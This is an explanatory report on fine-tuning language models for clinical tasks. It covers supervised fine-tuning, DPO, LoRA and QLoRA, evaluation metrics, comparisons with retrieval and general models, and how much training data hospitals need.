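# Fine-tuning large language models for medical tasks: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and guidance for clinical use

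## What fine-tuning is and what it is used for in medicine

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. Hospitals, researchers and companies use it to adapt general models to medical work, such as sorting clinical notes, summarizing reports or drafting replies to patients. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, while prompting only improves the instructions a user gives it. *Decoding large language models for radiology* (Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction because the two terms are sometimes confused in the medical literature.

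### From raw text to a model that answers questions

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text "The patient was admitted with chest", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and "pain" gets a high one. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. This procedure does not check whether the text is true, so a model can report a large pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) that appears nowhere in the scan or text it received. Researchers call this kind of error hallucination.

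Most of the information in a model's weights comes from pretraining. The developer runs the model over a very large collection of text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next token. According to *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026), this stage produces general command of language and broad knowledge of the world. Some medical developers then continue pretraining on medical text. For example, EHR-R1, a model for electronic health records, was further pretrained on the records of 3.5 million patients.

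Pretraining produces a base checkpoint (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights). A base checkpoint continues the text it is given, which does not always answer the user's question. If asked for the maximum daily dose of a drug, it may well produce more exam questions about drugs, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers therefore train it further to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse dangerous requests. The result is an instruct checkpoint, the kind of model that most people know from chat products.

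Pretraining costs much more than fine-tuning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step in building a family of open models at the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining the 32-billion-weight model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 high-end graphics processors. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning together took about nine more days, including repeated runs to find good settings. The estimated cost of the whole process was $2.75 million, at $2 per processor-hour. A hospital that fine-tunes an existing model does not have to pay for this work.

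Fine-tuning also requires choosing which checkpoint to start from, though some developers release only the instruct version. Medical papers often use "base model" to mean whatever model they started with. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way in its comparison of SFT with DPO, although both of its starting models were instruct checkpoints. The difference matters for safety because instruct checkpoints, unlike base checkpoints, have usually been trained to refuse some requests, and further tuning can weaken those refusals.

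### What each method trains on

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with reference answers, such as a thousand discharge notes, each with a good summary. Training makes the reference answers more probable, so the model learns to imitate them. Doctors can write the answers, or a stronger model can generate them.

DPO trains a model on preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt, one marked preferred and the other rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Developers usually apply DPO to a model that has already been trained with SFT.

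Reinforcement learning needs prompts and a way of scoring answers, but no reference text to copy. The model produces its own answers, a rule or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant used for several medical models, compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers sampled for the same prompt.

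These terms are used loosely. Ren and colleagues classify DPO as reinforcement learning, and Savage and colleagues call it a variation of reinforcement learning. But in its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs and doesn't require scoring new answers during training. This makes it simpler and cheaper to run, which is much of its appeal to small teams.

### LoRA and QLoRA

Until a few years ago, the main obstacle to fine-tuning was memory. A graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does the calculations, can only work quickly on what fits in its own memory. Running a model requires room for its weights. Training all of them also requires room for a correction to each weight and for the running averages that the training algorithm keeps, often at higher numerical precision. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of more than 780 gigabytes (GB) for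 training a model with 65 billion weights. This is about 12 bytes per weight, compared with two bytes to store a weight at the usual 16 bits.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights frozen. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. The weights sit in large tables, or matrices. For a frozen matrix *W*, LoRA trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and uses

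*W′* = *W* + *BA*

in place of *W*. (Implementations also multiply *BA* by a constant.) Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 4,096 rows and eight columns, and *A* has eight rows and 4,096 columns, the pair holds 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. The shared dimension, here eight, is the rank. *B* starts out as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as it did before.

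The trained pair, called an adapter, is small. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB and the size of the saved weights from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hospital could keep one general model and swap in one adapter for triage and another for radiology summaries. It could also add *BA* permanently to *W*, after which the tuned model runs as fast as the original.

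LoRA must still keep the frozen weights in memory, and QLoRA reduces the space they take by storing each in 4 bits, which allow only sixteen different values. Dettmers and colleagues spaced these values to suit the bell-shaped distribution that trained weights usually follow, and kept a separate scale for each block of 64 weights to limit rounding errors. The software expands the weights back to 16 bits for each calculation, and training changes only the adapter. The 65-billion-weight model then needed less than 48 GB, the capacity of a single professional graphics card. *FinLoRA* (2024), a finance benchmark, reports memory use for models of the size that most clinical studies use, and its figures apply to medicine because memory use does not depend on the subject of the text. Tuning Llama 3 with 8 billion weights took about 31 GB at 16 bits and about 8 GB at 4 bits. The 70-billion version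 took about 43 GB at 4 bits.

This lets hospitals fine-tune models on their own hardware, so patient records need not leave the building. For *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*, an emergency department project on stroke, researchers tuned a small model on 450 annotated records in about six hours, using 4-bit storage to reduce the model from about 16 GB to 4 GB. The experiments in *Clinical Note Generation From Doctor-Patient Conversations* ran through an online platform on a modest Tesla T4 processor, which could not handle full fine-tuning.

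Even QLoRA may need more than one GPU, because long documents and large adapters also take up memory. At Massachusetts General Hospital, Shakya, Khaneja and Wagholikar (2025), in *For clinical data extraction, QLoRA attains accuracy close to LoRA*, tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 54,000 case summaries, using adapters of rank 256 and texts of up to 5,120 tokens. LoRA needed four 24 GB cards and 4-bit QLoRA needed two. QLoRA took 43 hours and LoRA took 29, because QLoRA has to repeatedly expand the compressed weights during training.

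4-bit tuning may also reduce accuracy slightly. Dettmers and colleagues found that it matched 16-bit tuning on general benchmarks. Shakya and colleagues found it 2 to 4 points worse on their extraction task, though still 8 to 14 points better than the untuned model. They tested one model on one dataset of published case summaries, which are tidier than hospital notes, so a team would benefit from measuring the gap on its own task.

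Whether LoRA performs worse than training every weight depends mostly on the amount of data. In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines found no difference on small and medium-sized datasets, but LoRA did worse once the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. Clinical datasets are rarely that large, so where the adapters go matters more. Hu and colleagues attached them only to the attention matrices, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. Thinking Machines got clearly better results by adding adapters to all the layers, and Dettmers and colleagues had needed to do the same to match full fine-tuning. The stroke project used adapters only in the attention layers, so its results may have been worse than LoRA could have achieved.

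### The clinical tasks

Many medical tasks consist of turning one text into another. With the help of 29 clinicians, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) listed 121 of them in *MedHELM*, from generating a differential diagnosis to assigning billing codes. Most of this report discusses six kinds of task.

In note classification, the model reads a clinical note and assigns it a label from a fixed list. One MedHELM dataset consists of notes on children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The model labels each note yes or no, depending on whether the clinician recommended training the parents in managing behavior, which is the first-line treatment for young children with the disorder. A clinic could use these labels to check its care against the guideline without anyone rereading thousands of notes.

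One use of fine-tuning is to extract specific facts from free text. In an example from Vahdati and colleagues, a head scan report describes a skull fracture, a scalp hematoma and "acute subarachnoid hemorrhage in the right frontal sulci", among other findings. When asked whether there is bleeding inside the skull and of what type, the model should answer "Yes, subarachnoid hemorrhage". Shakya and colleagues had a model sort the information in each case summary into 13 categories, such as symptoms, laboratory values and drug treatment.

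**Summarizing.** A radiologist writes down the findings and then an impression, the short conclusion that the referring doctor needs most. A summarizing model writes the impression from the findings. From the head scan report above, it might write "Acute subarachnoid hemorrhage and nondisplaced left parietal skull fracture." Related systems write prose from other kinds of input. The one in *Enhancing Clinical Workflow Efficiency in Flow Cytometry Reporting with LLMs* turns a set of laboratory results into a narrative interpretation.

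**Triaging messages.** *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* describes how patients increasingly write to their clinics, where medical assistants or care coordinators typically read the messages first and pass some on to a physician. A triage model does part of this sorting. For example, it should label "I've had chest pressure since this morning and my left arm feels numb" as "urgent, physician" and a request for a copy of a vaccination record as "not urgent, medical assistant".

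**Diagnostic reasoning.** The model receives a description of a patient and names the likely diagnosis or the right treatment. Researchers mostly take their cases from medical licensing exams. A simple case might describe a student with fever, a stiff neck and cloudy spinal fluid, and the expected output would be "bacterial meningitis". Exam cases are tidier than the information doctors get from real patients, so scores on them are limited evidence of how well a model would do in practice.

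**Answering patients.** The model takes a patient's question and writes a reply, normally as a draft for a clinician to edit. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reproduces a draft from a general model not tuned for this task. The patient had evidently written about an improved knee, a painful elbow and some test results. The draft suggested that an x-ray or a referral for physical therapy might be necessary and left the decision to the coming appointment. It was 103 words long, compared with 59 for the physician's own reply. Tuned models do not always write better drafts than a strong general model. In *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, physicians rated ChatGPT's drafts above those of smaller models tuned for the task.

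### Precision, recall and F1

For classification, triage and extraction, researchers usually report three numbers calculated from counts of right and wrong answers. In an invented example, a model searches 100 notes for those that record monitoring for drug side effects, and 20 of the notes do.

| | Note records monitoring | Note does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the note | 16 | 8 | 24 |
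| Model does not flag it | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged notes that are relevant, here 16 of 24, or 0.67. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of relevant notes that the model flagged, here 16 of 20, or 0.80. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.73 in this example.

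Accuracy would be higher, at 88 percent, but it makes a model look better than it is when few cases are positive. A program that never flagged anything would be right about 80 of these notes and miss all 20 that matter. F1 also has a weakness in medicine, because it gives precision and recall equal weight. In message triage, a false alarm takes up a minute of a physician's time, while a missed emergency can be fatal, so anyone judging a triage model needs to see its recall for urgent messages separately. For extraction, the score also depends on what counts as a match. Shakya and colleagues counted an extracted term as correct only if both its exact boundaries and its standard medical code matched the reference, and their best model reached an F1 of 0.78 under that rule.

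### The choice that clinical teams face

A clinical team with a few hundred or a few thousand labeled examples and one or two graphics processors can now try nearly any of these methods, but it has much less help in choosing among them. Savage and colleagues compared SFT and DPO because they found little guidance on when to use each. A year later, Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models*, wrote that it was still unclear how fine-tuning compares with supplying the model with relevant documents alongside each question, or with combining the two. Vahdati and colleagues found no consensus on how to evaluate model-written text even in radiology, which has several scores designed for its own reports. Hospitals still largely decide for themselves how much evidence of safety they need before using a tuned model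 with real patients.

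## Deciding whether to fine-tune at all

Before fine-tuning a model to summarize records or sort messages, a hospital team can try a better prompt, a system that looks up relevant documents, or a stronger general model. These are usually quicker to set up than fine-tuning, and for some tasks they work better.

### The alternatives

Improving the prompt costs the least. A prompt can define each label, fix the format of the answer and include a few worked examples (few-shot prompting). A clinician can read and change it in an afternoon. The main limit is length, because the model has to process the whole prompt again for every patient.

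Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or retrieval for short, searches a collection of documents, such as the hospital's own guidelines, and copies the best-matching passages into the prompt. When a guideline changes, the hospital only has to replace the document, whereas a tuned model may keep giving the old advice until someone retrains it. Clinicians can also check an answer against the retrieved passages. But retrieval doesn't help if the search misses the right passage.

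A stronger general model needs no labeled examples or training, and it is often the most accurate option. The strongest models run only on servers outside the hospital, so the hospital has to send patient text to those servers, and the developer decides when to change or retire the model. Some records cannot be sent there, as in a study of dental notes described in a later section.

Privacy and control over versions are reasons to run an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) on the hospital's own machines. People often give them as reasons to fine-tune, but an untuned model run this way is just as private and stable as a tuned one. Fine-tuning matters here because the models that fit on a hospital's hardware are usually weaker than the best commercial ones, and training on the hospital's own task is one way to make up the difference.

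Running a model locally does not always save money. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and estimated the cost per question. At $2 per hour for a high-end processor, the best open-weight model, GLM-4.7, cost more per question than GPT-5.1 and scored lower. It also used over five times as many tokens as GPT-5.2. The researchers had not optimized the local software for speed, so a hospital that did might pay less. A small tuned model would be much cheaper to run than GLM-4.7, but the hospital would have to pay for labeled examples, testing and retraining.

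### Medical models against the models they came from

The simplest way to find out whether medical training helps is to compare a medical model with the model it was trained from. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) did this for seven medical language models on 13 sets of medical questions, many of them from exams. With three worked examples in each prompt, the medical model did significantly better than its starting model in 12.1 percent of comparisons, tied in 49.8 percent and did significantly worse in 38.2 percent.

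Earlier papers had usually reported gains from medical training. Their results differ from those of Jeong and colleagues partly because of the prompts. Small changes in layout can shift a model's score, and a prompt that suits one model may not suit another, so Jeong and colleagues tried up to 110 combinations of format and examples for each model and used the best one. They also resampled the test questions 10,000 times to see which differences could be due to chance. When they used one fixed prompt for both the medically trained model and the original, and skipped the significance test, the training looked more useful than it was.

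*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended the group's work to clinical notes. It compared ten medical language models with their starting models and added questions about clinical notes, such as whether a note shows that the patient has diabetes or what an abbreviation in it stands for. On these questions, the medical models won 26.7 percent of comparisons, tied 16.7 percent and lost 56.7 percent.

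These results are now mostly of historical interest because the models are based on Llama 2, Llama 3 and an early version of Mistral. They also do not settle whether a hospital should tune a model for its own task. The developers adapted these models mainly by continued pretraining on medical articles and guidelines, although some added exam questions or chat data. A general model's pretraining data may already include much of that text, but it does not include a particular clinic's decisions about which messages are urgent. A few hundred labeled messages might be enough to train the model on those decisions.

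One part of the extended study comes closer to the hospital's situation, because the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on training questions for the task before comparing them again. The medical models were then on average 1.6 percent more accurate on medical knowledge questions and had no significant advantage on clinical notes. So a team that planned to tune on its own data had little to gain from starting with a medical model, at least with models of that generation.

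Newer medical models do better. Warner and colleagues compared six of them with their starting models on benchmarks whose answers a program can check. They left out older medical models as badly outdated. They scored each model by win rate, a summary of how often it outperforms the others in the suite.

| Starting model | Medical model | Win rate, starting model | Win rate, medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
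| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B 1.5 | 0.321 | 0.376 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | AntAngelMed 100B | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Baichuan-M3 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

Five of the six models improved, but the gains for AntAngelMed and Baichuan-M2 are doubtful. Elsewhere in the same paper, Ling Flash and AntAngelMed have win rates of 0.487 and 0.489, which would mean almost no gain. Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and its starting model is not, so the medical content may not explain its lead. Warner and colleagues also used standard prompts for each benchmark instead of searching for the best prompt for each model. In the earlier work, using standard prompts had made medical models look better than they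 were.

The Baichuan models did best on open-ended tasks, where other language models graded the answers. Baichuan-M3 had a win rate of 0.568 on these tasks, compared with 0.516 for its starting model. Baichuan-M2 had a win rate of 0.476, compared with 0.413 for Qwen3 30B, a newer general model of similar size, although the two scored about the same on the checkable questions. Many of the checkable questions are exam questions, which are a weak guide to clinical usefulness, so the open-ended results may matter more to a hospital.

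Whether medical fine-tuning appears to help can depend on which general model is used for comparison. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) put 63 open-ended questions about HIV care to ten models, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 5. Two medical models with 70 billion weights, Med42 v2 and Meditron 3, scored 3.45 and 3.40 for clinical reasoning, while Llama 3.3, a general model of the same size, scored 3.68. But Med42 v2 was built on the older Llama 3, so its lower score may partly reflect the older base model. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues warn against concluding from such comparisons that medical tuning does not work. In their one closely matched pair, MedGemma 27B scored 3.87 for reasoning and Gemma 3 27B scored 3.51, and MedGemma also scored higher on understanding the question and recalling medical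 facts.

### Tuning against retrieval

MedGemma's lead over Gemma shrinks when both models get the relevant documents. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested models on writing the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Three language models graded each conclusion against the published one, from 0 to 5. With only a meta-analysis's title and a prompt that made them work in steps, Gemma 27B scored 1.77 and MedGemma 27B 2.17. When they also had the abstracts of all the pooled studies, they scored 2.58 and 2.72.

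Retrieval therefore improved Gemma by about 0.8 points, twice as much as medical training had. The remaining difference of 0.14 narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), so medical training may still help, especially since a real search is never perfect. In a more realistic test, the system had to find the abstracts itself in a collection of 25,000, most of them irrelevant. With five documents per search, Gemma scored 2.37 and MedGemma 2.68, but Ha and colleagues did not test whether that larger gap was significant.

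The same experiment also supports using a stronger general model. Gemini Flash 2.5 scored 2.90 with no documents, higher than MedGemma scored with all of them. One of the graders was another Gemini model, which could have favored Gemini Flash 2.5, but the gap is large.

Retrieval has its own risks. When Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in the abstracts, every model produced a fluent but false conclusion. A hospital that relies on retrieval has to keep its document collection correct and current, because the model may not detect errors in it.

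On the HIV benchmark, Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues used retrieval to give two models excerpts from American, European and World Health Organization guidelines, and both scored slightly lower. Sometimes the guidelines did not contain the answer, and in other cases the model discussed the excerpts instead of answering the question. After the researchers removed the questions that the models had said the guidelines could not answer, retrieval raised the small Llama 3.1 8B's scores on the harder questions but still lowered them on the simple ones.

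*Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of fine-tuning with a well-built untuned system. The researchers built a system to summarize hospital stays for coronary bypass surgery, using Llama 3.1 8B with its weights unchanged. The system first condenses the record into a timeline, keeping turning points such as the start of a drug and dropping routine repetition. It then retrieves summaries of similar past patients to use as examples. The researchers also revised the prompt repeatedly, using past cases to find recurring faults. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model with LoRA on 4,135 cases. They tested everything on 403 other cases.

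| Measure | Untuned 8B, basic prompt | Untuned 70B, basic prompt | Untuned 8B in the full system | Tuned 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (word overlap with the physician's summary) | 30.7 | 40.8 | 52.8 | 47.7 |
| AlignScore (factual consistency) | 22.8 | 21.9 | 30.8 | 44.4 |
| MEDCON (overlap of medical concepts) | 18.4 | 23.3 | 30.4 | 36.8 |

Both approaches made the 8B model better than an untuned model almost nine times its size. The untuned system matched the physicians' wording more closely, but the tuned model scored clearly higher on factual consistency and medical concepts, which matter more in a discharge summary. Gao and colleagues describe the untuned system as nearly matching the tuned model, but the 14-point gap in factual consistency seems too large for that description.

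The tuned model was also at a disadvantage. It worked from the full record, without the timeline or the similar cases, and its adapters covered only part of the attention layers, which Thinking Machines found works worse than covering all the layers. Gao and colleagues did not try giving a tuned model the condensed timeline as its input.

The untuned system was easier to move to another kind of surgery. On 34 patients who had part of a lung removed, it reached a ROUGE-1 score of 40.7. The model tuned on heart patients scored 23.7, worse than the 30.5 it scored without tuning. Part of the untuned system's advantage came from the researchers adapting its prompt to lung surgery and giving it 662 lung cases to search, but neither step required retraining.

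Fifteen surgeons rated the untuned system's summaries for ten heart patients, giving them an average of 3.6 out of 5 for correctness. The surgeons knew that a model had written the summaries. They did not rate the tuned model's summaries, so it is unclear which they would have preferred. The whole system runs on a single 48 GB GPU and takes about seven seconds per patient, which makes it a realistic option for a hospital that must keep its records in-house.

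### Small tuned models against large general ones

For several years, the best argument for tuning was that small models trained for one task beat much larger ones that relied on a prompt. *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 12 datasets drawn mostly from biomedical literature. The best earlier results, all from small tuned models, averaged 0.654, while GPT-4 with five worked examples averaged 0.486. GPT-4 did worst on tasks such as finding statements that two drugs interact, where its F1 was about 0.33, compared with 0.79 for the best tuned model. However, it answered 77 percent of medical licensing questions correctly, compared with 42 percent for the best tuned model.

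Much of that gap has since closed. Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, repeated the tests with GPT-5. It scored 0.786 on drug interactions, almost as high as the tuned model. It was still worse at marking the exact names of diseases (0.69 against 0.91) and chemicals (0.87 against 0.95) in a text. Its summaries scored about half as high as those of the tuned models, but that score measures overlap with the wording of a reference summary, which SFT trains a model to imitate. Hou and colleagues still recommend tuned models for extracting facts from large numbers of documents, with a general model to resolve ambiguous cases. Stronger general models have come out since GPT-5's release in August 2025, so the remaining gaps may now be smaller.

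Doctors may also prefer a small tuned model's answers. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025), doctors compared answers from GPT-4o and a tuned medical model with 8 billion weights, without knowing which was which. The team wrote 500 new test cases, so neither model could have seen them in training. For factual accuracy in summaries, the doctors preferred the tuned model 47 percent of the time and GPT-4o 25 percent. For extracting facts from clinical notes, the figures were 35 and 24 percent. On open-ended medical questions with no source document, the tuned model did not beat GPT-4o for clinical relevance.

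John Snow Labs, which developed the tuned model, also ran this study. The paper describes the doctors as employees in one place and as external contractors in another. The doctors also agreed poorly about factual accuracy. The reliability of a single doctor's ratings was 0.08, where 1 means perfect agreement. The study didn't test an untuned version of the 8B model, so it can't show how much of the result came from tuning. The study is reasonable evidence that a small model can produce summaries that some doctors prefer to GPT-4o's, but weaker evidence that those summaries are more accurate.

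### Which commercial models customers can still tune

Tuning a commercial model would let a hospital adapt a strong model using its own examples. Papers from 2025 noted that most commercial providers did not offer DPO. OpenAI offered both DPO and SFT, but on May 7, 2026, it announced that it was closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Direct preference optimization*, new users can no longer get access, and eligible existing customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027.

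Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI shuts down their base model. GPT-4.1 nano and all its fine-tuned versions were due to stop working on October 23, 2026. A clinic that depended on one of them would have to move to another model and repeat its testing by a date OpenAI chose.

Other providers still offer tuning. Microsoft (2026) published a guide in February to using DPO on its Foundry platform, and its undated documentation lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as models that customers can tune this way. The software company Tessl (2026) wrote in May that Google still offered tuning of Gemini through Vertex AI, and that Amazon offered tuning of Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. This account is secondhand, so a buyer should check with Google and Amazon which versions and methods they support. Alibaba Cloud's *Direct Preference Optimization* explains how to run DPO on the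 company's platform. OpenPipe offers DPO for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, according to its *DPO Quick Start*.

A new customer can still buy DPO in late 2026, but often only for models that are one or more generations old. A tuned GPT-4.1 may well do worse than the newest general model with a good prompt. Hospitals should also read the terms of service. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide to SFT and DPO for developers, states that the company's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating individual patients. These restrictions don't apply to open-weight models, which a hospital can tune with LoRA or QLoRA and keep for as long as it likes.

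### When tuning is worth trying

Fine-tuning is most likely to help with a narrow task that staff repeat often and whose answers have a fixed format, such as extracting diagnoses or writing one type of summary. The case for it is weaker for open-ended medical questions, where large general models have an advantage and the correct answer may change when guidelines are updated.

A team should first build the best system it can without fine-tuning and test it on its own records. It should try several prompts, add documents where relevant, and clean up the input. Cleaning up the input greatly improved the heart surgery summaries. If the system performs well enough, the team has no reason to fine-tune.

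If it isn't, the errors show what to try next. A model that lacks a fact, such as the hospital's current dosing rule, probably needs retrieval. Tuning is more promising when the model has the information it needs but keeps misusing it, for example by labeling routine messages as urgent or leaving out what the surgeons always want to see. The team also needs enough correct examples to train the model, with some set aside for testing. The stroke project described earlier used 450 annotated records, and the heart surgery study used about 4,000. If the department expects its forms or patients to change soon, the examples may be out of date before the tuned model has been useful enough to justify the work.

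A fair test should compare the tuned model with the same model before tuning, giving both the same input and each the prompt that suits it best. If the law and the hospital's contracts allow records to go to an outside provider, the test should also include a current commercial model, because a small model can improve a lot with tuning and still be the worse choice.

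## How supervised fine-tuning works and what it achieves

Most teams that decide to tune a model begin with SFT, even if they plan to use DPO afterwards.

### The loss

For each example, the training software runs the model on the prompt *x* followed by the reference answer *y*, and records the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer. The SFT loss is the negative logarithm of these probabilities, added up over the answer:

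*L* = −Σᵢ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yᵢ*₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives token *i*, based on the prompt and the answer tokens before it. Suppose a reference summary begins "Acute subarachnoid hemorrhage", and after the first two words the model gives "hemorrhage" a probability of 0.2. That token adds −log 0.2, or 1.61, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11. The software calculates which small change to each trainable weight would lower the loss, makes the changes and moves on to the next batch of examples. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch.

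In *DocTalk*, Gohar, Mozumder and colleagues (2026) tuned models to answer doctors' questions about discharge notes. They calculated the loss only on the answer tokens, which is common practice. Otherwise, much of the training would go into predicting the text of the notes.

The loss measures similarity to a single reference answer. If that answer is "No acute findings", a model that favors "Unremarkable study" gets a high loss, even though the two phrases mean the same thing. The loss also gives the choice between "left kidney" and "right kidney" no more weight than the choice between "shows" and "demonstrates", although confusing left and right could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side.

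### From records to a tuned model

*Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for a typical hospital task, extracting data for research databases from breast and kidney pathology reports, prostate scans and bone marrow reports. Annotators, mostly medical students, read the reports and entered the facts in a table. A short script turned each row into a text answer, and a prompt defined every field, including which breast lesions count as high-risk. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on the pairs of reports and answers.

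Someone has to check the answers before training. In the test reports, a second annotator agreed with the first on every field only 82 percent of the time, on average. The researchers attributed 49 percent of the disagreements to human error, such as confusing left and right, and 39 percent to ambiguous reports. A team can correct the errors, but it needs a written rule for the ambiguous reports, or the model will learn from contradictory examples.

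The team then divides the data into a training set, a validation set for making choices during development and a test set for measuring the final model's performance. Each patient's records should all go into the same set, because hospital notes repeat earlier notes, and a model can score well on a text that closely resembles one it was trained on. The test records should also be more recent than the training records, because the hospital will use the model on future patients, and forms, staff and guidelines may have changed by then.

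With only a few hundred examples, an instruct checkpoint is usually the easier starting point, since it only has to learn the task. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, needs more care. Liu and colleagues got every field right in 89.3 percent of reports at a rate of 0.0001, compared with 80.3 percent at 0.00001 and 5.0 percent at 0.001. Adapter rank and the number of epochs made little difference. A poor result at a single learning rate is therefore very weak evidence that tuning doesn't work for a task.

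Training loss can keep falling long after the model has stopped improving, because the model starts to memorize the training examples. Loss on the validation set then flattens or rises. When Jeong and colleagues tuned models that read medical images as well as text, they measured validation loss after every epoch, for up to ten epochs. They stopped when it no longer improved and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. A low loss does not guarantee good clinical answers, so it's worth grading some validation answers by hand too.

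Nobody should look at the test results until all these choices are final. A team that adjusts the prompt after seeing its test score has started fitting the model to those patients, and the next score will overstate how well the model works on new patients.

### Who writes the reference answers

Having clinicians provide the reference answers gives a team the most control over them, but the model also learns the clinicians' personal habits. Liu and colleagues describe their tuned model's performance as human-level. It matched the first annotator on every field in 90.0 percent of reports, while the second annotator did so in 81.9 percent. However, if the first annotator also labeled the training reports, the model had many examples of how that person settled unclear cases, and the second annotator did not. The result shows that the model can replace the first annotator in building a database,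 but it is weaker evidence that the model reads reports more accurately than a person.

Existing material costs much less, and a hospital's own notes already have the style its staff expect, but they also contain old mistakes. *MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2026) is a collection of French medical exam questions. An expert checked 150 of them and found nine with wrong answers, seven with answers outdated by newer guidelines, and four without the information needed to answer them. Training on questions from the collection raised the accuracy of BioMistral, a 7-billion-parameter medical model, by 15.64 points on questions with one correct option. But the test questions came from the same source, so a model that had learned an outdated treatment could be marked correct for choosing it. Routine clinical notes probably contain more errors than exam questions, which teachers write with care.

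A stronger model can write hundreds of answers in an afternoon. Gohar and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 500 questions and answers from discharge notes, and a licensed medical expert reviewed each pair. They then tuned six smaller models and measured F1 for medical concepts, which compares the concepts in a model's answer with those in the reference. The best tuned model's score rose from 0.21 to 0.49. Since the 70B model also wrote the test answers, some of this gain must come from learning which details the 70B model tends to mention.

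Two of the models also answered yes-or-no questions about research abstracts. The 70B model had not written these questions. Fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 93.1 to 97.7 percent. A program that always answered "yes" would score 92.8 percent, so accuracy makes the original model look much better than it was. Fine-tuning raised the model's Matthews correlation, which is 0 for such a program and 1 for perfect answers, from 0.66 to 0.84. The other model's correlation rose only from 0.68 to 0.71.

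A stronger model's mistakes carry over as well, and a later section describes what wrong medical advice in the training data can do.

### How many examples are enough

Savage and colleagues point out that many papers on fine-tuning use over 30,000 examples, more than a single hospital or clinic could realistically collect. Narrow tasks need far fewer. Liu and colleagues retrained their model on a quarter, half and all of each training set to see how many reports it needed to match the second annotator. It needed 100 breast reports, 95 kidney reports, 43 prostate reports and 72 bone marrow reports. The breast, prostate and bone marrow sets were the smallest they tried, so even fewer reports might be enough for those tasks. Each full training run took one to three hours on one graphics processor, which would have cost at most $2.40 to rent.

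Other tasks need more training examples. In *Autonomous International Classification of Diseases Coding Using Pretrained Language Models*, a smaller, older kind of language model learned to assign diagnosis codes, and its accuracy leveled off at about 500 records. *SynthEHR-eviction* covers the harder problem of working out from clinical notes whether and how a patient has faced eviction. Llama 3.1 8B improved from an F1 of 0.67 with 200 examples to 0.86 with 3,000. Qwen 2.5 7B peaked at 0.91 with 5,000 examples and fell to 0.85 with 10,000. The drop may be due to overfitting or to variation between training runs.

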